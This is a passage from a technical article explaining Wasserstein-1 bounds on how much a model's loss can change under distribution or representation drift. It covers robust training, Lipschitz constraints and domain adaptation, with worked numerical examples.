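# Wasserstein bounds on the effect of representation drift between source and target distributions

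## How a distance between distributions limits a change in loss

Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from its training data. For example, a hospital may use a model trained on X-rays from a different make of scanner, or a language model may receive questions in a style that was rare in its training text. The model's average error can then rise, and its operators want to know in advance by how much.

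Between two distributions, the expected loss changes by at most L times W1. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the steepest rate at which the loss can change. W1 is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn the first distribution into the second. This distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible. Gaspard Monge began the subject in 1781 with a problem about moving earth for fortifications, and Leonid Kantorovich defined the distance in 1939 in a work on planning production. Its usual name comes from Leonid Vaseršteĭn, who worked with it thirty years later.

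Between 2017 and 2026, researchers applied the inequality to the internal representations of neural networks, for purposes ranging from domain adaptation to comparing compressed variants of a language model. The proof takes three lines. It is harder to judge whether the resulting bound is useful, because that depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook in such a short proof.

### Encoder, head and two kinds of drift

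Most neural networks can be split into an encoder and a head. The encoder φ turns an input x, such as an image or a sentence, into a representation z = φ(x), which is a list of numbers. The head h turns z into a prediction. A loss function gives higher scores to worse predictions, and the model's risk is its expected loss under a stated distribution. The split can come after any layer, with all later layers forming the head. Its position affects both numbers in the bound because it determines which representations are compared and how many layers can amplify the differences between them.

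The source distribution, P, is the distribution of the training inputs, and the target distribution, Q, is the one on which we want to bound the loss. If x is drawn from P, the representation φ(x) has a distribution called the push-forward of P through φ, written φ#P.

Representation drift is a change in the distribution of z. It can occur when the inputs change but the encoder doesn't, as with the new scanner, which means comparing φ#P with φ#Q. It can also occur when somebody retrains, fine-tunes or compresses the encoder while the inputs stay the same, which means comparing φ#P with φ′#P. A histogram of the representations can look the same in both cases, but the second has the advantage that every input has an old and a new representation, which can be compared directly.

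### The inequality and its proof

Let P and Q be any two distributions on the same space, of either inputs or representations. For now, the loss ℓ(z) depends only on the point z; we reintroduce labels later.

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. It amounts to a removal plan: for each place in P, how much of the mass there goes to each place in Q. A plan may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Some plan always exists, because drawing z and z′ independently is already a coupling. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives the definition of the distance for general metric spaces. With ordinary vectors and p = 1 it reads

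W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of E‖z − z′‖.

The Lipschitz constant L of ℓ is the largest value of |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖ over all pairs of distinct points, so the values of ℓ at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them.

The proof starts from any coupling at all. Since the coupling keeps both marginals, the difference of the two expectations is the expectation of a difference:

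E_P ℓ − E_Q ℓ = E[ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)].

The size of an average is at most the average of the sizes, and the Lipschitz property limits each of those:

|E_P ℓ − E_Q ℓ| ≤ E|ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L·E‖z − z′‖.

The left-hand side does not depend on the coupling, so one may pick the cheapest, and this gives

|E_P ℓ − E_Q ℓ| ≤ L·W1(P, Q).

This argument does not rely on any property of neural networks. The middle line also holds for every coupling, so a valid bound does not require solving the transport problem exactly, though a suboptimal coupling gives a looser bound.

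Textbooks usually derive the same inequality from a stronger theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

W1(P, Q) = the maximum of E_P f − E_Q f over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The equality has two parts. The first, that no such f gives a gap larger than W1, follows from the argument above with L = 1. The second, that some f gives a gap exactly equal to W1, is harder to prove. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) separates the two and outlines the standard proof of the second. Finding the coupling with the smallest expected distance is a linear optimisation problem, so it has a dual. Suppose a haulier charges f(z) to collect a unit of mass at z and g(z′) to deliver it at z′, and may never charge more in total than the distance between the two points. The dual problem is to maximise the haulier's income. Because the limit on the total charge is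 a distance, the best prices have the form g = −f with f of Lipschitz constant 1, as Peyré proves, and the income becomes E_P f − E_Q f. The last step is to show that the maximum income equals the smallest expected distance, which Peyré does for compact spaces with a separating-hyperplane argument.

The bound on the loss uses only the easy claim, that no function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a gap larger than W1. The hard claim is that some such function has a gap of exactly W1. For any distance D smaller than W1, L·D fails to limit the change for that function, so W1 is the smallest distance that works for all Lipschitz losses. The bound may still not be tight for a particular loss. As Peyré notes about worst-case losses, a fixed loss may not vary in all the directions that the extreme case requires.

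For example, suppose the source has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 0.2 and half at 1.4. The amount a of mass that moves from 0 to 0.2 determines the coupling, and the average distance is 1.1 − 1.6a. This is smallest when a takes its largest possible value, 0.5. Half the mass then moves 0.2 and the other half moves 0.4, so W1 = 0.3. Independent pairing (a = 0.25) gives an average distance of 0.7.

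For the loss |2z − 1|, whose slope has size 2 everywhere except at its corner, the bound allows a change of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. On the source the loss is 1 at both points, so the risk is 1. On the target the losses are 0.6 and 1.8, so the risk is 1.2. The actual change is 0.2, a third of what the bound allows, because the loss fell by 0.4 for the left half of the mass and rose by 0.8 for the right half, and the bound counts both changes as increases. With the loss 2z, both movements increase the loss, and the risk rises from 1 to 1.6, the full change the bound allows. Dividing this loss by 2 gives the function z, whose mean is 0.5 on the source and 0.8 on the target. This confirms that W1 is 0.3, since no coupling can move the mass by less on average than the difference between the means.

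### Total variation and KL when nothing overlaps

Statisticians have older ways to compare distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is infinite if the first distribution puts mass where the second has none. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL that is always finite.

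All three lose track of distance when the distributions do not overlap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, a point mass at 0 and a point mass at t, for Jensen–Shannon and W1. Peyré makes the comparison with total variation, in a convention that doubles its size. On the 0-to-1 scale the values are these:

| Distance between point masses at 0 and t | t = 0 | t = 0.01 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
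|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 | log 2 | log 2 | log 2 |
| W1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

A shift of 0.01 and a shift of 10 have the same values in the first three rows. Representations come close to this point-mass case. Zhao notes that the range of a smooth map from a few dimensions into many is a thin, low-dimensional surface, and that two such surfaces can lie side by side without touching. The same geometry applies to a wide encoder layer if its inputs vary in only a few ways. Finite samples cause a similar problem. A sample from a continuous distribution sits on finitely many points, to which that distribution gives probability zero. The KL divergence from sample to distribution is therefore infinite at any sample size, while W1 between them goes to zero as the sample grows (Peyré uses this as a standard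 counterexample). In engineering work on uncertain physical systems, *Wasserstein sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (2020) uses Wasserstein distances because its distributions are on spaces of functions, where they tend to have no overlap and total variation is at its maximum of one.

Total variation also gives a bound, through the same inequality with a different distance between points. If that distance is 0 when two points coincide and 1 when they differ, W1 equals total variation, as Peyré shows, and the Lipschitz constant of a loss equals its range, the highest value minus the lowest. So the change in risk is at most the range of the loss times the total variation. In the example above, the supports are disjoint, so total variation is 1, and the losses at the four points run from 0.6 to 1.8. The bound is therefore 1.2, twice the Wasserstein bound and six times the actual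 change.

Total variation is a coarser measure of distance than W1, but its bound also works for losses that jump. Suppose the loss is 0 up to z = 0 and 1 beyond it, as it can be when counting classification errors. Moving a point mass from 0 to a tiny positive t raises the risk by 1, while W1 is only t, so no finite Lipschitz constant L makes the W1 bound hold for every t. The total variation between the two distributions is 1, so its bound correctly allows for the increase.

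### Bounding the drift itself

The inequality uses the drift to limit the change in loss. It is often useful to bound the drift itself by something easier to inspect, and this bound differs between the two kinds of drift. *Multiscaling in Wasserstein Spaces* (2025) states both inequalities.

For one encoder and two input distributions,

W1(φ#P, φ#Q) ≤ Lip(φ)·W1(P, Q),

where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder. To prove it, take the cheapest coupling (x, x′) of the inputs and send both members through φ. The pairs (φ(x), φ(x′)) form a coupling of the representations, and no pair has moved apart by more than a factor Lip(φ). One consequence is that a bound computed from the representations is never looser than the bound that starts from W1 between the inputs and multiplies by the constants of both encoder and head. It may be much tighter. An encoder can collapse exactly the variation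 in which source and target differ, such as the brightness of a scan, and then the representations hardly drift although the inputs did.

For two encoders and one input distribution, the natural coupling pairs each input's old representation with its new one:

W1(φ#P, φ′#P) ≤ E‖φ(x) − φ′(x)‖.

Sagiv (2019), in *The Wasserstein Distances Between Pushed-Forward Measures with Applications to Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this case for simulation, where an engineer replaces a function that is slow to compute with a faster approximation and hopes that the distribution of the outputs stays about the same. Earlier work had found that two functions can be close while the densities of their outputs are not. Sagiv proved that the distance between the functions still bounds the Wasserstein distance between their output distributions.

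If the encoder is a single linear layer with weight matrix W, and an update changes W to W + ΔW, the difference between the two representations of x is ΔW·x. Its length is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Averaging gives

W1 ≤ ‖ΔW‖·E‖x‖.

With inputs of average length 10 and an update of operator norm 0.02, the representations drift by at most 0.2. This bound is useful because one can compute ‖ΔW‖ from the weights, or cap it during training, without running the new model on any data. But it assumes the worst case, in which every input points in the direction the update stretches most. Suppose the update acts along a single direction and the inputs have 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates. Then E‖x‖ is about 64, while the component of x along that direction has an average size of about 0.8, so the bound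 overstates the movement by a factor of about 80.

If both the inputs and the encoder change, the triangle inequality adds the two bounds, Lip(φ)·W1(P, Q) for the inputs and the average of ‖φ(x) − φ′(x)‖ over the target inputs for the encoder. Something similar happens inside a transformer with fixed weights. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, so the map applied to each token depends on all the others, and changing the input also changes the map. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives both kinds of push-forward estimate for this setting. Peyré proves a stability result for such maps in which the two effects also add, with one constant for the movement of the points and another for the change in the map.

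When an encoder is updated, W1 between the old and new distributions of z can be zero even though the labelled risk changes. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the old encoder be φ(x) = x, and let the new one be φ′(x) = −x. The distribution of z is the same before and after, so W1 = 0. But if the label is the sign of x, a head that was always right is now always wrong. L times W1 therefore does not, in general, bound the change in labelled risk. The average paired distance, E‖φ(x) − φ′(x)‖, is an upper bound on W1 and equals 2 in this example. Because each input keeps its label, L times this distance does bound the change in labelled risk, provided that L limits the slope of the loss in z for every label.

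### Why a small W1 means nothing by itself

If we multiply every representation by a constant c > 0 and divide the weights the head applies to them by c, leaving its biases unchanged, every prediction stays the same, and so does the risk on any distribution. But all distances between representations are multiplied by c, and therefore so is W1. The Lipschitz constant L of the loss as a function of z is divided by c, so the product L·W1 stays the same.

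Rescaling the earlier example by c = 0.01 puts the source at 0 and 0.01 and the target at 0.002 and 0.014. W1 falls from 0.3 to 0.003, but the loss becomes |200z − 1|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 200, so the bound is still 0.6. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, obtain a constant with the same structure. For a two-layer network and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the loss can change with the input at a rate of at most ‖v‖·‖w‖, the product of the Frobenius norms of the two weight matrices (each the square root of the sum of squared entries), so a tenfold increase in one norm and a tenfold decrease in the other leave this limit unchanged.

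A reported W1 between representations therefore has no meaning until the scale is fixed, which is the first purpose of a norm constraint. One can normalise the representations to a set length, cap the operator norm of the head, or report L·W1 and leave the scale free. Capping the update ‖ΔW‖ is not enough on its own, because an update that is small next to 1 may be large next to the weights it modifies, and a head with large weights will magnify it. The risk is greatest when training minimises W1 directly, because an optimiser with no norm constraint can reach any target W1 by shrinking z and scaling up the head to compensate.

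The product L·W1 doesn't change under uniform rescaling of the representations, but it does depend on the relative size of their coordinates. Suppose the representations have two coordinates, the head uses only the first, and drift moves them by 5 along the second. If the head has slope 1, the bound is 5 but the true change in loss is zero. Shrinking the second coordinate alone would lower the bound without altering L or any prediction. A bound can therefore be loose simply because the network stores unused information in large numbers.

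### Three conditions

In practice, the loss depends on a label y as well as the representation z. The inequality applies to the model's expected loss at a given z, averaged over the labels that occur there: ℓ̄(z) = E[ℓ(h(z), y) | z]. Three conditions must then hold.

The loss must be Lipschitz. Absolute error and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, both qualify, and Nguwi and Privault build their results on losses of this type. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has Lipschitz constant √2 as a function of the head's raw output scores. Squared error qualifies only if predictions and labels are bounded, and the error rate does not qualify. The head contributes its own constant, and for deep networks the available estimates of it can be enormous. Less obviously, the labels must not change abruptly between nearby representations.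 If the label flips from 0 to 1 at some point in the space of representations, and the head predicts 0.8 on both sides, the absolute error drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at that point. The averaged loss then has a jump even though the head and the loss function are both Lipschitz.

Labels must also depend on z in the same way in both distributions. Otherwise ℓ̄ differs between the source and the target, and the proof fails because it compares the values of a single function at two points. The sign-flipping encoder violated this condition even though W1 was zero. A change in the inputs can also violate it, for instance when the target contains the classes in different proportions and two of them overlap in representation space.

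Finally, the distance has to be estimated from samples, because P and Q themselves are unknown in practice. The W1 distance between a sample and its own distribution shrinks slowly in high dimensions, and the representations in a large language model have thousands of dimensions. The error estimate that Nguwi and Privault use falls as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, so even at d = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples.

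## Limiting the Lipschitz constant in training against a worst-case shift

Estimating W1 takes a sample from the target distribution, and developers often have none when they train a model. Distributionally robust training does without one. The developers choose a radius δ and minimise the worst risk that the model could have under any distribution within W1 distance δ of the source:

minimise over f the worst value of E_Q ℓ_f(z), for all Q with W1(Q, P) ≤ δ,

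where ℓ_f is the loss of model f. A hospital that will replace its scanner but doesn't yet know with which make is in this position. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, add the case of contaminated training data, where the recorded responses are off by a small amount on average.

The adversary may move the points by an average distance of at most δ. With δ = 0.1, it may move every point by 0.1, or move 1% of the points by 10 and leave the rest alone. Adversarial training on images is stricter, because it limits how far each point can move.

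An example in Lee and Raginsky (2018), *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, shows that robust training can choose a different model from ordinary training. The data are uniform between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and another has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks the second model, since its loss is 0 at every training point. Now let δ = 0.01. The adversary can then move the 14% of the mass closest to 1 up to that point, which gives the second model a risk of 1.4. Robust training therefore picks the first model, whose risk is still 1.

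If ℓ_f has Lipschitz constant L, the inequality L·W1 holds for every distribution in the ball, so the worst-case increase in risk is at most δL. Computing the worst case itself looks hopeless, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions, but this problem has a dual too. The worst risk equals the minimum, over all prices γ ≥ 0, of

γδ + E_P[ sup over z′ of ℓ(z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖ ].

The adversary's gain from moving a point is now the rise in loss minus γ times the distance moved. If γ is at least L, no move yields a positive gain, and the expression in square brackets equals ℓ(z). Setting γ = L therefore gives the risk plus δL, the same bound as before. Lee and Raginsky prove that the best γ is never above L, so a developer need only search between 0 and L. Some methods fix γ in advance to avoid this search. With W1, fixing γ at L or more turns robust training back into ordinary training,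 since no point moves.

### When the worst case reaches the bound

The increase is exactly δL if the adversary can spend the whole budget at the steepest slope. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens in an unbounded space if, from some point z0, the average slope of the loss towards ever more distant points approaches L:

limsup of (ℓ(z) − ℓ(z0)) / ‖z − z0‖ = L, as ‖z − z0‖ → ∞.

Under W1, the adversary can move a tiny share of the mass very far. The Huber loss with L = 1 is u²/2 for an error u between −1 and 1 and |u| − 1/2 beyond that. If the model makes no errors on the source and δ = 0.1, moving every point by 0.1 raises the risk by only 0.005. Moving 1% of the points by 10 raises it by 0.095, and moving fewer points farther brings the increase arbitrarily close to 0.1. The worst case under W1 can therefore depend entirely on the slope of the loss where there are no data.

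In a bounded space, such as the space of representations normalised to a fixed length, mass can move only a limited distance. For this case, Liu and colleagues require that the loss rise at the full average slope L from z0 to points at least some fixed distance away, and that the source have some mass in every neighbourhood of z0. These requirements don't quite guarantee that the risk can increase by δL, because the proof moves just enough mass from near z0 to reach a transport distance of δ, and there may be too little mass there. For example, if the loss is z, the data are uniform on [0, 1] and δ = 0.6, both requirements hold at z0 = 0. But the risk starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so it can increase by at most 0.5, not 0.6. The upper bound of δL on the increase still holds.

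With a loss that is not Lipschitz, the worst-case risk over a W1 ball can be infinite, as *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) notes. Squared error is the usual example. In a ball of radius δ, an adversary can use the full radius by moving a fraction ε of the points a distance δ/ε. This raises the risk by roughly δ²/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks. The remedy is to use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on squared distances. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the Wasserstein-2 ball is the largest Wasserstein ball on which the worst-case squared error stays finite.

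Penalizing long moves more heavily also changes which slopes matter. For small δ and a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case increase over a Wasserstein-2 ball of radius δ is about δ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss on the data, rather than δ times the steepest slope anywhere. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) had derived a similar approximation in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* and used it to justify gradient penalties, including one on the critic of a generative network.

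### A linear head

Suppose the encoder is frozen, the head predicts w·z, and the loss is |y − w·z|. The adversary may move representations but not labels. Moving z by Δ changes the prediction by w·Δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖·‖Δ‖ and exactly that if Δ is parallel to w. So the adversary moves each point along w, in whichever direction makes its error larger, and

worst risk = average loss + δ‖w‖.

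For w = (2, 2, 1) the norm is 3, and with δ = 0.1 every error grows by 0.3. No other shift within the budget raises the average error more.

Robust training of this head is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the norm of w, which statisticians have long used to reduce overfitting. A head with an average loss of 0.5 and a norm of 3 has a worst risk of 0.8. A head with an average loss of 0.6 and a norm of 1 fits the source less well, but its worst risk is 0.7, so robust training selects it.

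*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* states the result for linear regression with any Lipschitz loss and any norm, as long as the labels stay fixed. The penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures movement. For example, if that norm is the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (2, 2, 1), the penalty is 5 and the increase is 0.5. The rescaling argument also implies that δ has no meaning until the scale of z is fixed.

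Gao and colleagues show that if the adversary may also move labels, and moving a label one unit uses as much of the budget δ as moving a representation one unit, the increase becomes δ times the larger of ‖w‖ and 1. Moving a label by one unit changes the error by one unit, so the adversary moves only representations when the head has norm 3 and does better by moving labels when it has norm 0.5. In the second case the penalty is a constant δ, and shrinking w further doesn't reduce it.

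For squared error with the Wasserstein-2 distance and fixed labels, the worst-case risk has a similar formula, (√R + δ‖w‖)², where R is the ordinary risk. With R = 1, δ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 3, this is 1.69. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives unified conditions under which such equivalences hold for piecewise linear regression losses. These equivalences are exact because a linear head has the same slope everywhere, and they do not hold in general for neural networks.

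### The product of the layers' norms

For a deep head, developers usually fall back on δL, with an upper bound in place of L. The standard bound is the product of the operator norms of the layers after the encoder. It holds because each layer can stretch the difference between two representations by at most its operator norm, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases that difference. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1024. If the loss has slope 1 in the head's output and δ = 0.1, the resulting bound on the increase in risk is about 102.

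The product of the layers' norms is a tight bound only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer's output is largest. Suppose ten linear layers act on two coordinates, where odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and even layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 2, so the bound is 2^10 = 1024. But each even layer undoes the layer before it, so the true Lipschitz constant of the ten layers is 1.

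The product can also change when the function does not, because the rescaling argument works for single neurons too. For example, a ReLU network might have two hidden neurons that each copy one input, and an output that adds them. The product is then 1.4, and rescaling one neuron by a factor of 10 raises it to about 10. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show that this symmetry can make another family of weight-based bounds arbitrarily loose.

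Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard. A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same neurons are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among these linear pieces. A network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of activity, and no known efficient method finds the worst one in every network. Some upper bounds are tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants but take more computation, and the output layer of a language model has a simple, sharper constant. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a developer who wants a bound for a whole transformer has to modify the attention or restrict the inputs.

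### Ways to enforce the limit

Developers can keep the product small during training by limiting the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. The largest singular value is the operator norm.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. The optimiser matters because Muon's updates have an operator norm of at most the learning rate η, whereas AdamW's updates have no such limit. Weight decay multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − λη at every step, so with Muon, a matrix of norm w has a norm of at most (1 − λη)w + η after the next step. If w is no larger than 1/λ, the new norm isn't either, which makes 1/λ a strict cap. With AdamW, weight decay pulls the norm down but doesn't guarantee a cap.

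| Method | Effect on the weight matrix | Guaranteed operator norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay with AdamW | shrinks all singular values by the same small proportion | none |
| Weight decay with Muon | the same | at most 1/λ |
| Spectral normalisation | divides the matrix by its largest singular value | 1 |
| Spectral hammer | resets only the largest singular value to a chosen maximum | none, since several can grow in one step |
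| Spectral soft cap with Muon | pulls down large singular values and barely touches small ones | at most the chosen maximum |
| Orthogonal layer | sets all singular values to 1 | 1 |

A guaranteed bound on the norm can still be large. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 caps each layer's norm at 10, so the bound for ten layers is 10¹⁰. Spectral normalisation gives a bound of 1 at any depth if the estimate of the largest singular value is accurate. The usual iterative method approaches that value from below, so the true norm can be slightly above 1. Spectral normalisation also scales down the whole matrix, so directions that were already weak become weaker with each layer.

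Layers built to be 1-Lipschitz avoid this. An orthogonal layer with as many outputs as inputs preserves every length, so the product bound for a stack of such layers is 1, which is also the true constant apart from any reduction caused by the activation functions. The drawback is that such a layer can't shrink or discard any part of its input, even if half of the coordinates of z are irrelevant to the task.

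Newhouse and colleagues found that constraining the Lipschitz constant can leave the accuracy of small networks almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, an image classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 15 reached the same 45% accuracy as an unconstrained one with a bound of 7,619, and it withstood adversarial changes to the images better. Transformers lost much more accuracy. With a bound below 10, a 145-million-parameter model predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, the team had to loosen the constraints until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

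A product bound of 10²⁶⁴ is uninformative however small the shift. But the constraints did keep the representations small, which the bound does not reflect. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

### What a small constant costs

Some limit on the slope is necessary. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study classifiers that learn from generated images (the source) and then work on real ones (the target). The relation of label to input is the same in both. If the two distributions do not overlap and the class of models is rich enough, it contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on the source and nearly as bad as possible on the target, however small W1 is. The team built such a classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs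 of big cats and bears. They trained it on correctly labelled generated images and real images with inverted labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training does not seem to produce such classifiers. Across 90 architectures trained on generated images alone, the errors on generated and real images were strongly correlated, with an r² of up to 0.92.

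A Lipschitz condition excludes the extreme classifier and brings W1 back into play. The resulting theorem bounds the excess error on the target, which is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible one. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the excess error is at most

√(ε + r + L·W1).

The approximation error ε is the average KL divergence, on the source, between the true label probabilities and those of the best model in the permitted class. The sampling term r shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples. The proof has the same structure as that of the basic inequality. The KL divergence between true and predicted label probabilities is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant L, so its average changes by at most L·W1 between source and target. A standard chain of inequalities then converts the average KL divergence into an error rate, which introduces the square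 root.

Lowering L reduces the last term, but it also removes models from the permitted class, so ε goes up. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that the bound might be U-shaped in L. Liu and colleagues have a bound for robust regression in which one can see the shape. If K is the cap on the network's Lipschitz constant, d the number of inputs and α the smoothness of the true function (α = 1 means that its slope is bounded), two of its terms are

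K^(−α/(d+1)) + δK.

With α = 1, d = 1 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the sum is 1.01 at K = 1, falls to a minimum of about 0.41 near K = 14, and rises to 1.10 at K = 100. A larger δ lowers the best K. In higher dimensions, the first term falls so slowly as K grows that most of the benefit of a larger K disappears.

The synthetic-data theorem is a less useful guide to the best L than its form suggests. Odunlami and colleagues call their proof's use of Jensen's and Pinsker's inequalities "very pessimistic". Jensen's inequality replaces the average of a square root with the square root of an average. If the KL divergence is 1 on 1% of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, this step alone makes the bound ten times larger. Converting to an error rate loosens the bound further, because a classifier can make the right decision even when its probabilities are wrong. If the true probability of a label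 is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, the excess error is zero, but the bound is 0.48.

Training controls only part of L, which equals L_f + (B + F)·L_p. Here L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the model's score, L_p is that of the true label probability, and B and F are the largest sizes of the model's score and of the true log-odds. Norm constraints lower L_f and can lower B, but the task fixes F·L_p. One of the team's test cases uses a disc of radius 1 as the source and a thin ring around it as the target. In that case W1 is 0.38, F is 2.9 and L_p is 1, so even a model with L_f = 0 and B = 0 gets a bound of 1.5 on an error rate that can't exceed 1.

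Odunlami and colleagues recommend a different bound from the same paper, which uses the Lipschitz constants point by point. If a model's score is 2 at some input and its slope is at most 4, the score can't change sign within a distance of 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the true log-odds. So every source input that the model classifies correctly, meaning as the best possible classifier would, is surrounded by a ball in which the model remains correct. The excess error on the target is at most the share of target inputs outside all these balls. This bound has no square root and does not involve W1, but evaluating it requires knowing the true log-odds on the source.

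### Lee and Raginsky's bound for domain adaptation

Lee and Raginsky applied the robust approach to domain adaptation in 2018. In domain adaptation, developers have labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target, so they can measure δ instead of guessing it. The procedure computes the Wasserstein distance between the two samples of features, adds an allowance for sampling error, and uses the result as the radius of a ball around the labelled source sample. It then minimises the worst-case risk over that ball.

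The guarantee compares the trained model f̂ with f*, the best model in the class on the target. In the W1 version, with high probability,

target risk of f̂ ≤ target risk of f* + 2Lδ + sampling terms of order 1/√n.

The target lies inside the ball, so the target risk of f̂ is at most its worst-case risk. Because training minimised the worst-case risk, that of f̂ is at most that of f*, up to sampling error. The worst-case risk of f* exceeds its target risk by at most 2Lδ, because the worst-case distribution and the target each lie within δ of the source and hence within 2δ of each other. With L = 3 and δ = 0.1, the target risk of f̂ may exceed that of the best model, f*, by up to 0.6, plus sampling error. More training data will not reduce the 0.6.

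Lee and Raginsky point out that their bound, unlike earlier bounds for domain adaptation, has no term for the distance between the best source model and the best target model. The term is unnecessary because they assume that the shift comes from an invertible map that moves the features, preserves the label probabilities, and is also the optimal transport map from the source to the target. However, the optimal transport map need not preserve labels. In the sign-flipping example, it leaves everything in place, so the procedure would miss the shift entirely.

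If every model in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, ordinary training has the same 2Lδ guarantee as robust training, apart from the sampling terms, because the risks of f̂ and f* each change by at most Lδ between source and target. The 2Lδ term is therefore no evidence that robust training is better. Robust training has an advantage when the models have different Lipschitz constants. Its bound requires only f* to be Lipschitz, because the training objective itself keeps the worst-case risk of f̂ low.

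Later work changed the benchmark for the trained model. Lee and Raginsky compare the model with the best one in the same class, so a class that contains only constant predictions has an excellent guarantee but may be useless. Liu and colleagues also compare it with every function of a given smoothness, which adds the approximation term K^(−α/(d+1)) to their bound. The synthetic-data theorem includes the approximation error for the same reason. It also replaces the label-preserving map with the assumption that the label probabilities at each input are the same in both distributions and vary smoothly.

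The more demanding comparison makes the guarantees much weaker. For ten inputs and α = 1, Liu and colleagues' error rates imply that halving the error takes about 64 times as much data for an unconstrained network, 8,000 times as much for a norm-constrained one and, even if δ shrinks quickly enough as the data grow, 8 million times as much for their robust method. These figures come from upper bounds, and it remains open whether a better analysis or method could improve on the last one.

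The experimental results look better than the theory, but much of the benefit in the simulations probably came from the penalty's ordinary effect of reducing overfitting. With 1,000 training examples and a network whose Lipschitz constant was at most 10, robust training reduced squared error by about 10% whether or not the test data were shifted. In classification, where the shift reversed labels, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 86.6% without a shift, but only from 49.2% to 50.7% under the strongest shift.

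## Training an encoder to bring two domains together

Norm constraints reduce L in the product L·W1. Developers who have unlabelled target data can also reduce W1 by training the encoder until source and target representations follow similar distributions. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2017) presents a method for doing this and a theorem about the target risk. The theorem builds on a bound that Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) proved under a different assumption in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*.

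### A bound in kernel space

Redko and colleagues wanted a guarantee for methods that transport labelled source examples onto the target sample and then train a classifier on them. Their bound measures distance with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. Each kernel has a map ψ into a possibly infinite-dimensional space, where k(x, y) is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(y). The distance that mass travels from x to y is ‖ψ(x) − ψ(y)‖.

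The key assumption is that the loss ℓ, as a function of the input, belongs to the same space and has a norm of at most 1. Then ℓ(x) is the inner product ⟨ψ(x), ℓ⟩, and

E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ = ⟨E_Q ψ − E_P ψ, ℓ⟩ ≤ ‖E_Q ψ − E_P ψ‖ ≤ W1(P, Q).

The first inequality holds because ℓ has norm at most 1. The second holds because, under any coupling, the length of the average displacement is at most the average length of the displacements. No Lipschitz constant appears because the norm bound already makes ℓ 1-Lipschitz with respect to this cost.

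The middle quantity, ‖E_Q ψ − E_P ψ‖, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The proof first gives a bound in terms of MMD, then loosens it to one in terms of W1. Under this assumption, W1 can never give a better guarantee than MMD, which is one of the baselines in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

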